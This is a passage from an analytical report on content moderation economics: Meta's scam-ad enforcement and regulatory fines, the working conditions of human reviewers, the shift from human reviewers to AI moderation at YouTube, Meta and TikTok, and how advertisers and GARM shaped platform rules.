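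Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg didn't order it disbanded. On Threads, he said the pivot was intended to make teams "redouble efforts to fight frauds and scams globally" (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). After Reuters published its story, he added that Meta had stopped trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world so that it could focus on the most dangerous scams everywhere. By Meta's own estimate, about a quarter of all its ads for scams and banned products came from China, so it was an odd place to withdraw from, although moving a small team to worse problems can be sensible.

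The episode is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the share of banned ads fell when the work began and rose again after it stopped. But there was no comparison group, and Meta changed several things at once, so the figures can't show how much of the difference was due to the team itself. Outside auditors usually can't tell whether a problem persists because fixing it is expensive or because it is technically difficult. Here, the figures show that the higher level was technically avoidable, because Meta had already halved the share of banned ads in the same market within about six months.

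Meta also protected its Chinese partners from its own filter. Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads from most advertisers immediately. Flagged ads from its eleven main Chinese agencies stayed up until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen if reviewers were busy. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Horwitz tested this by paying agencies with access to protected accounts to run ads that suggested a weekly return of 10%. More than 20,000 people saw the ads, and Meta's software offered to write more enticing versions.

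In May 2025, Meta employees discussed 800 advertising accounts that had generated $28 million in a month from ads that broke the rules. More than three quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners who controlled them, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, after checking that colleagues in charge of growing ad sales wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

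Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that a platform can measure violations by agency and drop the worst agencies. He also argued that scams threaten Meta's business over time, because people who stop trusting ads stop responding to honest ones too. If he is right, Meta may later lose more revenue than it protected in 2025.

### When fines are large enough

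Meta's staff compared the revenue from scams with the likely penalties. One document put the likely fines at up to $1 billion. Another, from November 2024, said the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from legally risky scam ads would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". It also said leadership had decided to tighten checks on advertisers only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied this was company policy. But a plan that executives presented to Zuckerberg in October 2024 concentrated enforcement on countries where Meta expected regulators to act soon.

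Regulators mainly wanted identity checks for all advertisers. Meta estimated that these would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion at 2024 levels. Staff thought they could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

In Taiwan, the penalty for scam ads was large enough to change Meta's behavior. In 2024, regulators there ordered platforms to verify all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

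Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%. In Meta's tests, advertiser verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. The ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam over a longer period, when Taiwan was also scanning ads with its own AI system, so they probably overstate what verification achieved alone. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Some of the harm moved with the ads, as Meta staff wrote that it would. A rule in one country therefore costs the company less than its local effect suggests, and part of the local benefit comes from shifting harm to users abroad.

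Meta considered voluntarily verifying every advertiser, planned to announce this in 2025 and then dropped the idea. Meta (2026) said in March that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Meta was already facing lawsuits and questions from Congress, so the expansion may be another response to outside pressure.

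On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU. The Commission faults Meta for assessing the risk poorly, failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and giving users inadequate tools to report them. It suggests measures including advertiser verification and better training for human reviewers, but doesn't mention the 95% rule.

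Meta can still examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The company "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the 15 billion a day in the leaked documents, which is the number of times people see scam ads rather than the number of separate ads.

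If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine is over $12 billion, which exceeds the $7 billion a year that staff attributed to high-risk scam ads. A fine of $1 billion, the most that Meta's staff had anticipated, would equal less than two months of revenue from those ads.

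## What happens when human reviewers are cheap, or are replaced

A human decision costs far more than a classifier's, so a company that wants cheaper filtering can pay its reviewers less, hurry them or replace them. Nearly all the evidence comes from social platforms, which have done all three. The main exception concerns a group of workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI.

### Pay, speed and injury

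Sarah T. Roberts, a researcher at UCLA, was among the first to study content moderation closely. For her book *Behind the Screen* (2019), she interviewed moderators from Silicon Valley to the Philippines. Many worked for contractors on worse terms than the platforms' own staff, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from talking about what they saw.

In *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2018), Max Fisher of The New York Times reported that Facebook moderators felt pressure to review about a thousand posts a day, with eight to ten seconds for each. Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), in The Verge, described a Facebook contractor's site in Phoenix that paid moderators about $15 an hour. Facebook wanted 95% of decisions to be correct, but when auditors rechecked a sample, the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

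At $15 an hour, ten seconds of a moderator's time costs about 4 cents in wages. At $1.50 an hour, the lowest pay TIME found among Facebook's moderators in Kenya in 2022, it costs 0.4 cents. Low wages could in principle help safety, because the same budget would pay for more time on each post or for a second opinion. But judging by the daily quotas, platforms seem to have mostly wanted more posts reviewed.

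The work can also harm moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and similar conditions. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people, or about $4,600 each before legal fees. YouTube settled a similar case for $4.3 million in 2022. Neither sum is large for companies of this size. Without such lawsuits, these injuries cost the platforms very little, because the moderators usually work for other companies.

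In Kenya, the former moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022 over working conditions and the suppression of a union. About 185 moderators brought a second case in 2023, after losing their jobs when Sama stopped moderating for Meta. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed the claims to go ahead, but it didn't decide whether either company had broken the law.

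According to medical reports filed in the second case, more than 140 of the moderators were diagnosed with PTSD. These moderators were suing and had volunteered to be examined, so the figure can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. Meta says that it requires contractors to provide counselling and pay above the local industry standard, and that reviewers can blur images and mute sound.

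### Kenyan workers and OpenAI's filter

Sama also worked for OpenAI. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), in TIME, reported that starting in late 2021, about three dozen Sama employees read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT.

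The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total and set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the rate also covered its buildings, benefits, managers and quality checkers, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

The two sides also disagree about speed. Workers told TIME they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some more than 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70. At 250 passages, a worker has about two minutes for each, but an adult who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read 1,000 words. At 70, a worker has almost eight minutes for each, which is enough for careful reading.

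All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty. Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after a separate project that involved collecting disturbing images.

TIME's report didn't include error rates, so there is no evidence that these labels were bad. It does show that an AI company's filter depended on the same kind of outsourced labour as a platform's, sometimes from the same contractor. The labelling cost $200,000, and OpenAI could have paid several times as much without a noticeable effect on its budget.

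### How rushed labels turn into errors

Reviewers' everyday decisions often become training examples for classifiers. Even when reviewers are usually right, many of the posts they label harmful can be harmless. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 posts in a queue are harmful, and reviewers judge 95% of each kind correctly. They label 950 harmful posts and 450 harmless ones as harmful, so about a third of the "harmful" examples are wrong. At 88% accuracy, they label 880 harmful posts and 1,080 harmless ones as harmful, so more than half of those examples are wrong.

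If the mistakes are random, a classifier can still learn from them. Let e be the share of posts that reviewers mislabel in either direction, and p the true probability that a post is harmful. A classifier that learns the labels perfectly will then estimate this probability instead of p:

e + (1 − 2e)p

When e is 0.12, a post that is certainly harmful scores 0.88 and one that is certainly harmless scores 0.12. The posts stay in the same order, but a company that acts only above 95%, as Meta does with suspected fraudsters, would never act. This is fairly cheap to fix, because careful reviewers can label a small sample and engineers can use it to convert the scores back into real probabilities.

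Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. A reviewer with ten seconds per post will tend to react to alarming words, and may mark a post as hateful even though it repeats a slur only to condemn it. If many reviewers do this, the classifier learns to rely on single words, as Hartmann and colleagues found commercial filters do, and more labels of the same quality strengthen that reliance. A company that also tests the classifier on hurried reviewers' labels will count these mistakes as correct.

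*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on its moderation classifier, lists clear labelling instructions and quality control among the steps such a system depends on. Both require paying people who know the subject.

### Spring 2020 at YouTube

In March 2020 the pandemic forced platforms to send their reviewers home, and for several months software made many more decisions by itself. Companies normally automate where they expect it to work well or save money, which makes it hard to separate the effect of automation from the reasons for it. That is less of a problem here because the pandemic caused the change.

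According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company's reviewers clear millions of videos in a normal quarter that its software has wrongly flagged. Without those reviewers, YouTube could act on fewer flags and miss more harmful videos, or remove videos without a human check and make more mistakes. It chose to remove more videos, and accepted especially low accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

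YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, 27% more than the 9.0 million it removed in the same months of 2019 (Neowin, 2020). Comparing with the previous quarter's 6.1 million overstates the increase, because that figure was about two million below normal (WARC, 2020).

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, roughly in line with removals. But YouTube reinstated half of the appealed videos, up from a quarter. It restored 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

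The true number of wrong removals is very uncertain. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of all removals, but this is a minimum because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. If half of all removals were wrong, as about half of the appealed ones were, the number would be 5.7 million. But people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make that estimate too high. Many owners also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube had stopped issuing most penalties for removals that no person had checked.

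YouTube later brought some moderators back. YouGov, citing the Financial Times, reported that the automated systems had been "over-zealous".

### Spring 2020 at Facebook and Instagram

Facebook (now Meta) had the opposite problem in some of its most serious categories. The table shows how many pieces of content it acted on in each quarter of 2020, as first reported.

| Category | January–March | April–June | July–September |
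|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

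In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen (2020), the executive in charge of this work, blamed the shortage of reviewers for the falls in enforcement against self-harm content and against child exploitation on Instagram. He wrote that the company relied heavily on people in these areas, both to judge content and to improve the software that finds copies of it. He said the remaining reviewers had dealt with the most harmful material first.

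The self-harm figures are weaker evidence than they look. Facebook first counted some of the self-harm content it removed that year as violent content, and staff reclassified it after more reviewers returned, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. Part of the fall was therefore a counting error, and Meta doesn't say how large it was. The company also widened its rules on graphic self-harm content later in the year, which probably helped the rebound. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) points out that on Facebook itself, actions against self-harm content had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million before the first full quarter of lockdown, and then fell to 911,000.

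Technology also changed. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (2020) credits better matching of text and images with a 40% rise in actions against self-harm content on Instagram shortly before the reviewers left. This made the baseline for comparison unusually high.

Instagram's child exploitation figures are the most convincing. Removals halved when the reviewers left and returned to their old level the next quarter, and Meta's list of corrections includes no similar reclassification. Even so, removals can fall because people post less of something. Facebook estimated in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that self-harm and child exploitation each made up less than 0.05% of views, but that upper limit is too coarse to show whether users saw more of either.

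Actions against hate speech, by contrast, more than doubled. Rosen attributed this to better detection in English and wider automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. The number stayed high after reviewers began to return, which supports the explanation. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reported another rise on Instagram, to 6.5 million.

Some of the additional removals were mistakes. Gizmodo reported that Facebook had removed 533,000 posts as terrorist content and later restored them without any appeal from users. That is about 6% of the 8.7 million posts it acted on in that category. Facebook had largely stopped offering appeals, so users had no reliable way to point out other mistakes.

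Losing reviewers therefore increased both kinds of error. Companies removed more harmless posts where they let software act alone, and they probably missed more harm where a person normally had to decide. Neither platform had time to prepare, though, and the classifiers of 2020 were much worse at understanding context than the language models Meta uses now.

### Meta and TikTok cut their reviewers

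Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these contractors have included Accenture. Meta promised to switch only where the new systems consistently did better than its current methods. It said people would still play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

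The change happened faster than "the next few years". In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to about 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Some later accounts describe this as a plan to automate 90% of all moderation, which goes further than the original report.

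Insiders told the newspaper that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason. According to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), by the internet rights campaign group APC, Meta had cut 8,000 jobs in May, including some in the teams that enforce its rules.

Employees complained to the Financial Times that the models were removing harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), staff told the Guardian in November that the AI handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and that mistakes had become harder to correct. One employee had tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed. These employees know the system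 from the inside, but they may fear for their jobs, and their examples can't show how often the system fails.

Users have also had trouble reaching a person. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

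Meta says its older tools caused all five bans that the newspaper raised, so these cases aren't evidence against the new models. They do show why appeals matter, because a wrong ban from any tool lasts much longer if no person reviews it.

TikTok is further along in replacing human moderators with AI. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator, told Elton that people catch what the software misses, including child sexual exploitation and terrorist material. The 97% figure is consistent with her account because it counts only videos that were removed, and the remaining 3% is still more than five million videos in three months.

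In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of moderators in London, shortly before staff there were due to vote on recognising a union. The company said the cuts were part of a reorganisation to concentrate its safety work in fewer locations. The cuts would therefore shift some of the work to other people and only some of it to AI. Dismissed moderators have challenged the cuts at an employment tribunal, accusing TikTok of trying to stop the union. TikTok denies this.

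### Meta's test of AI against human reviewers

Meta's main answer to its critics is that, in testing, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. If that holds across all kinds of content, replacing human reviewers improves safety whatever the motive. In May 2025, Meta claimed only that language models did better than people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, so the technology has apparently improved.

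Meta hasn't published the size of the test, the languages and types of content it covered, or who decided which answers were correct. It also hasn't said what counts as a mistake. If both wrong removals and missed violations count, the result is compatible with more wrong removals, as in this invented example with 1,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules.

| | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
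| Violations found | 150 | 165 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 35 |
| Harmless posts removed | 50 | 52 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 87 |

The AI finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes, yet it removes slightly more harmless posts. If Meta counts only wrong removals as mistakes, the number of harmless posts removed would fall from 50 to between 43 and 44, and the AI would be better both at finding violations and at leaving harmless posts up.

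An average can also hide a serious failure in a rare category. In spring 2020, Facebook acted on about 1.4 billion pieces of spam and 1.5 billion fake accounts. The drop of about half a million in Instagram's child exploitation removals would have barely changed a total that included the spam and fake accounts. The number of mistakes also depends on the number of decisions. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes over 15% more decisions than people did, it makes slightly more mistakes in total.

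Readers also need to know how skilled the human reviewers in the comparison were and how much time they had. It is much easier for an AI to outperform a contractor who has ten seconds for each post than an experienced reviewer who has five minutes and speaks the language. If Meta compared its AI with hurried reviewers, part of the AI's advantage comes from the company's earlier decision to give them so little time.

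The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says Meta also trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, and heise online specifies that these included decisions on appeals. Decisions on appeals are useful for training because someone has already looked at the post twice. But slang and tactics change, and a company that stops paying people to make such decisions will eventually run short of new examples.

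### What automation does better

The best argument for replacing human reviewers is that the work injures them. When software removes a video of abuse on its own, no moderator has to watch it. Meta mentions repetitive reviews of graphic content as work it wants to hand over to software. Some people will still have to look at such material to train and check the models, as the Kenyan workers did for OpenAI, but far fewer than if a person reviewed every case.

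Software is also faster, and a quick removal can prevent harm that would happen during a two-day wait for a correct decision. Of the videos YouTube removed in spring 2020, 42% had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

Wider language coverage may be the biggest gain. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. For speakers of a language in which Meta employed few or no reviewers, the alternative to an imperfect AI may be almost no protection. But staff complaints about nuance outside English suggest that quality still varies by language.

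In Meta's early tests, the new systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta gives no more detail about these tests than about the later one. The scam figure, at least, doesn't depend on how hurried the reviewers were, because they weren't catching those attempts at all.

Automated removal also seems to change behaviour. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software was more likely to act on comments that scored above a threshold, so the study compared people whose comments scored just above it with people whose comments scored just below. The two groups had written almost equally bad comments, so any later difference between them probably came from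 the software's action.

People whose comments Facebook's software deleted broke the rules less afterwards, and this effect lasted longer than the drop in how much they commented. Hiding comments had no clear effect. Facebook therefore got better behaviour without a lasting loss of activity, so improving safety didn't conflict with revenue here. One of the researchers worked at Meta. The study compared automated deletion with no deletion, so it can't show whether a human decision would have worked as well.

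### Savings or accuracy

Meta's denial that cost matters is hard to believe when the reported savings are in the billions, though the same change can also improve accuracy. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes internal plans to shrink many teams across the company using AI, which suggests that Meta wanted fewer employees in general. Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plans when the technology fell short, so performance did limit the cuts somewhat.

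The order in which Meta hands over reviewers' work to AI would be good evidence of whether its reason is accuracy or savings. If the reason is accuracy, AI should take over first where it beats people by the most, and people should keep the categories in which they do better. If the reason is savings, AI should take over first where the wage bill is largest. To check this, outsiders would need the date each contract ended and the error rates for people and AI in each category and language, with wrong removals and misses counted separately. Accuracy would be an unlikely reason for ending a contract before the AI had passed its test.

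Meta could also publish what happened afterwards. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of posts, including posts that the AI left up, because appeals reveal almost nothing about missed harm. Meta's budget would also help, by showing whether some of the savings paid for better protection elsewhere, such as specialists in self-harm or neglected languages.

Meta's published figures compare AI with people, but the two can also work together. Anthropic improved its weapons filter by combining two classifiers that tend to make different mistakes, and combining a language model with an experienced reviewer may help in the same way. A company that cared only about accuracy would test that combination on its hardest cases before dismissing the reviewer.

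## How advertisers shaped platform rules

Platforms that depend on advertising have to satisfy advertisers as well as users. Meta, for example, focused on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands partly to keep advertisers happy. Critics say that platforms' rules in general have drifted towards protecting brands.

If the critics are right, we should see platforms change their rules soon after events that threaten their revenue or reputation, and more slowly after equally serious harm that advertisers never hear about. Their rules should also cover content that embarrasses advertisers more thoroughly than content that injures people. Rule changes that no advertiser wanted, or that protected users but hurt advertisers, would be evidence against the critics' view. The evidence comes from social platforms and news sites, because chatbots have only recently begun to carry ads.

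### YouTube in 2017

In 2017 the journalist Alexi Mostrous revealed that software was placing well-known brands' ads on YouTube videos linked to terrorist groups. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and other large companies stopped advertising there. YouTube then rewrote its rules on who could earn money from ads (Hill, 2025, *Stop hate for profit*).

YouTube's main tool was demonetisation, which leaves a video up but removes the ads. Creators whose channels qualify for a share of advertising revenue then lose that income. Software judges whether each eligible video is safe for brands, helped by tags the creator supplies. A moderator reviewing a complaint can also decide that a video breaks no rule but shouldn't carry ads. If a creator earns $2 per thousand views and the software wrongly removes the ads for the first 100,000 views, the creator loses $200. By the time an appeal succeeds, a video about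 the news may have few viewers left.

In early 2018 YouTube also stopped sharing revenue with channels that had fewer than 1,000 subscribers or less than 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. YouTube said that 99% of the channels affected had earned less than $100 in the previous year, so most of them lost little. That figure leaves out established channels that still qualified but lost the ads on particular videos, and some of their owners lived mainly on advertising.

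Creators who discussed serious subjects were most at risk of losing ad income. *From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023) reports that Google's guidelines ruled out ads on videos "discussing terrorism or sensitive current events like war, death, or tragedy", even if the advertiser had chosen the least restrictive setting. In 2019, independent investigators found that words such as "gay" triggered demonetisation, while otherwise identical videos without them kept their ads. Some creators stopped using such words as tags, which made their videos harder to find. A group of LGBTQ creators sued in California and lost, because American law gives platforms almost complete discretion over moderation.

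Both the timing and the remedy fit the critics' account. Removing ads from a terrorist group's video protects the brands but leaves the video available to potential recruits.

### Tumblr in 2018

Hill describes Tumblr's ban on adult content as an attempt to attract advertisers, but the dates alone suggest that Apple was the more likely cause. Apple removed Tumblr's app from its App Store in mid-November 2018, after child sexual abuse images got past the site's filter. Tumblr had good reason to act quickly because new users couldn't download the app, and it announced the ban on 3 December.

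But child abuse images were already illegal and against Tumblr's rules, whereas the new ban covered lawful adult nudity. A former Tumblr engineer told Vox that the ban had been an official project for about six months, and that Tumblr's owner, the phone company Verizon, couldn't sell ads next to pornography. If this account is right, Apple may have affected when Tumblr announced the ban, but Tumblr had already decided on it.

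The law is another possible reason. In April 2018 the United States passed FOSTA, which removed some of Section 230's protection from sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Many sex workers used Tumblr, and banning all adult content would have been cheaper than working out which of their posts created a legal risk. The timing of a project that began around June 2018 fits the legal and advertising explanations equally well.

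If Tumblr banned adult content to raise revenue, the ban failed. Similarweb estimated that monthly visits fell 29%, from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019. Trans people and sex workers lost an important meeting place. Verizon sold the site in August 2019, reportedly for less than $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013, though it had lost most of that value before the ban.

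### Facebook in 2020

In 2020, a month after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. They called the campaign Stop Hate for Profit, and wanted Facebook to act against racism and harassment, support the victims and answer to outsiders for its decisions. About 1,100 advertisers joined the boycott, some under pressure from their employees.

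According to Hill, Facebook's revenue didn't dip during the boycott and was over $21 billion that quarter. The 100 largest advertisers had accounted for less than 20% of revenue a year earlier, and millions of smaller ones kept advertising as usual during the boycott. Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook wouldn't change its policies over a threat to "a small percent of our revenue".

Facebook did, however, create a senior civil rights post, set up a team to study bias in its algorithms, remove some extremist groups and, in October, ban Holocaust denial. The campaign counted several of these changes as victories. The number of removals is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence, because the big increase in action against hate speech came in the spring, before the boycott, and the number then levelled off.

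The advertising industry also wrote its own standards. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, after a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GARM's members included large advertisers, their agencies and the main platforms. In September 2020 it published a "brand safety floor", which defined content that no ad should appear beside, and a scale of risk for sensitive content above that floor.

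Hill found that the campaign's opposition to racism didn't carry over into GARM's documents. They listed hate speech alongside explicit sexual content, piracy, profanity, spam and debated social issues. The difference makes sense given who wrote each set of demands. A civil rights group wants Facebook to protect a Black user from threats wherever they arrive, while an advertiser wants to know what appears near its ads and whether it can trust the platform's figures. Threats in a private message injure the user but don't embarrass the advertiser. The advertiser may well see a calm video about racism in the police as a risk, even though it injures nobody.

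GARM's standards were also more convenient for Facebook than the boycotters' demands. In its response to the campaign, Facebook cited its GARM membership as proof that it took the problem seriously. This let it say that it was meeting advertisers' standards without agreeing to those demands.

### From safety to suitability

Brand safety concerns content that would damage almost any brand. After 2017 the industry increasingly spoke of brand suitability, which depends on the advertiser. A brewery may accept swearing that a toy maker would avoid. Griffin argues that suitability leads to less variety in what advertisers will pay for, even though it ought to lead to more.

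Griffin describes four ways in which advertisers' wishes affect what users see. Platforms ban some content outright, and Meta told advertisers that Facebook's rules matched or exceeded GARM's floor on every topic. Platforms demonetise other content, and they let each advertiser keep its ads away from still more. They may also design recommendations to favour posts that advertisers like. Griffin acknowledges no conclusive evidence shows that demonetised videos get fewer recommendations, although platforms have an obvious reason to promote videos that earn them money.

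Platforms usually offer individual advertisers three tiers of settings. YouTube introduced "expanded", "standard" and "limited" inventory after the 2017 boycott, and Meta and TikTok later offered similar choices. The middle tier is usually the default, and Griffin expects most advertisers to keep it. Meta and TikTok both sorted content with software from the company Zefr, which based its categories on GARM's. GARM divided eleven topics into high, medium and low risk. Its high-risk content included discussion of debated social issues in a "negative or partisan context", which would cover a lot of ordinary political argument.

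When several platforms use the same categories and similar default settings, a creator who makes videos about abortion law would lose most of her ads on all of them at once. If each platform had its own categories, she might keep her ads on some. Griffin therefore expects platforms' rules to become more uniform. She also expects them to reflect American tastes worldwide, since every member of GARM's steering committee was based in the United States or Britain.

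Griffin calls the result selective censorship. Creators who need ad income avoid subjects that would lose them ads, while sexualised posts by celebrities, which attract advertisers, often escape enforcement. Filtering mistakes make this worse, because advertisers lose so little when a filter is overcautious.

The formula W/(W + M), used earlier for Meta's fraud rule, also gives the level of risk at which an advertiser should avoid a video. Suppose skipping a harmless video costs the advertiser 1 cent, because the next video is nearly as good, and an embarrassing placement costs it $10. It should then avoid any video with more than about a 0.1% chance of causing embarrassment. This calculation leaves out the creator's lost income, which is a harm to someone outside the decision. Meta, by contrast, bans a suspected fraudster, who is a paying customer, only when it is 95% sure.

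Griffin worked from companies' policy statements and earlier research, so she explains the incentives well but can't show how many creators changed what they made. "Censorship" is also a strong word for removing ads from a video that stays up. Hill suggests there may be good reasons to distinguish commercial constraints from censorship, which usually means restricting particular political speech.

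### Keyword blocklists and the news

News publishers have to deal with a cruder tool, the keyword blocklist, which is a list of words that an advertiser gives to its ad-buying software. The software checks a web page for those words before bidding for space there, and doesn't bid if it finds one. If "shot" is on the list, the advertiser avoids reports of murders, but also reports about vaccines and basketball.

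When advertisers block a word, publishers lose money even if another advertiser buys the space. If ten advertisers would bid for space beside a football report but eight of them block the word "war", only two will bid for space beside a war report, so the price falls.

Few measurements exist, and most come from companies with an interest in the result. CHEQ, which sells an alternative to keyword lists, reported in 2019 that the lists wrongly flagged 57% of neutral or positive stories on major news sites, and 73% on two LGBTQ publications, The Advocate and PinkNews. It estimated the annual cost to American news publishers at $2.8 billion, which may be too high because an advertiser that avoids one news story often buys space beside another. Vice Media said in 2020 that its coverage of George Floyd's death and the protests earned 57% less per ad view than its other news.

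A 2024 survey of about 50,000 American adults by the marketing group Stagwell suggests that ads beside grim news mostly don't hurt brands. People rated brands about equally whether the ads appeared beside stories about crime and war or beside sport and entertainment. Stagwell was campaigning for more advertising in news at the time, but if its result is right, many blocklists cost publishers money without protecting brands.

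### Where advertisers got results

Advertisers have also obtained protections that others had requested for years. In February 2019 a YouTube user showed that people were leaving sexual comments under videos of children, and that YouTube's recommendations led from one such video to the next. Disney and Nestlé suspended their ads within days. By the end of the month YouTube had disabled comments on tens of millions of videos featuring children. Journalists had reported similar comments in 2017, so the company had known about the problem for well over a year.

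The 2017 boycott also had effects beyond demonetisation. YouTube said it had removed more than 150,000 violent extremist videos between June and December that year. Pressure from advertisers was probably only part of the reason. Terrorists had attacked London and Manchester that spring, and the British and German governments were threatening platforms with fines.

Pressure from advertisers is especially useful in the United States, where the First Amendment prevents the government from banning most hate speech but companies can still refuse to pay for it. Hill quotes Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, complaining that "there's no economic model" based on advertising for far-right sites. People who think such sites cause serious harm can reasonably take his complaint as evidence that the pressure works.

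In all these cases, though, the harm was easy to see and appeared close to an ad. Companies had a much stronger commercial reason to protect children from sexual comments on public videos than from what strangers wrote to them in private messages.

### GARM and the charge of collusion

Each company can choose where to advertise, but critics of GARM objected that competitors had made that choice together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, alleges that from 2018 the largest advertising agencies used GARM and another trade body to agree on a common minimum standard that covered "misinformation". Normally, agencies would compete to offer the best brand safety tools, and a client who disliked one agency's standard could try another. If all the agencies use the same standard, clients lose that choice, and a lawful website that doesn't meet it can lose most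 of its advertising at once.

The agencies in the FTC's case control more than $81 billion of American ad buying, according to the law firm Proskauer, so an agreement among them could badly damage a small publisher. The FTC also alleges that firms such as NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, used the misinformation label to cut off funding for disfavoured political views. Griffin, whose politics are very different, also worries that common standards give large advertisers power over lawful speech. The World Federation of Advertisers has always replied that GARM's standards were voluntary.

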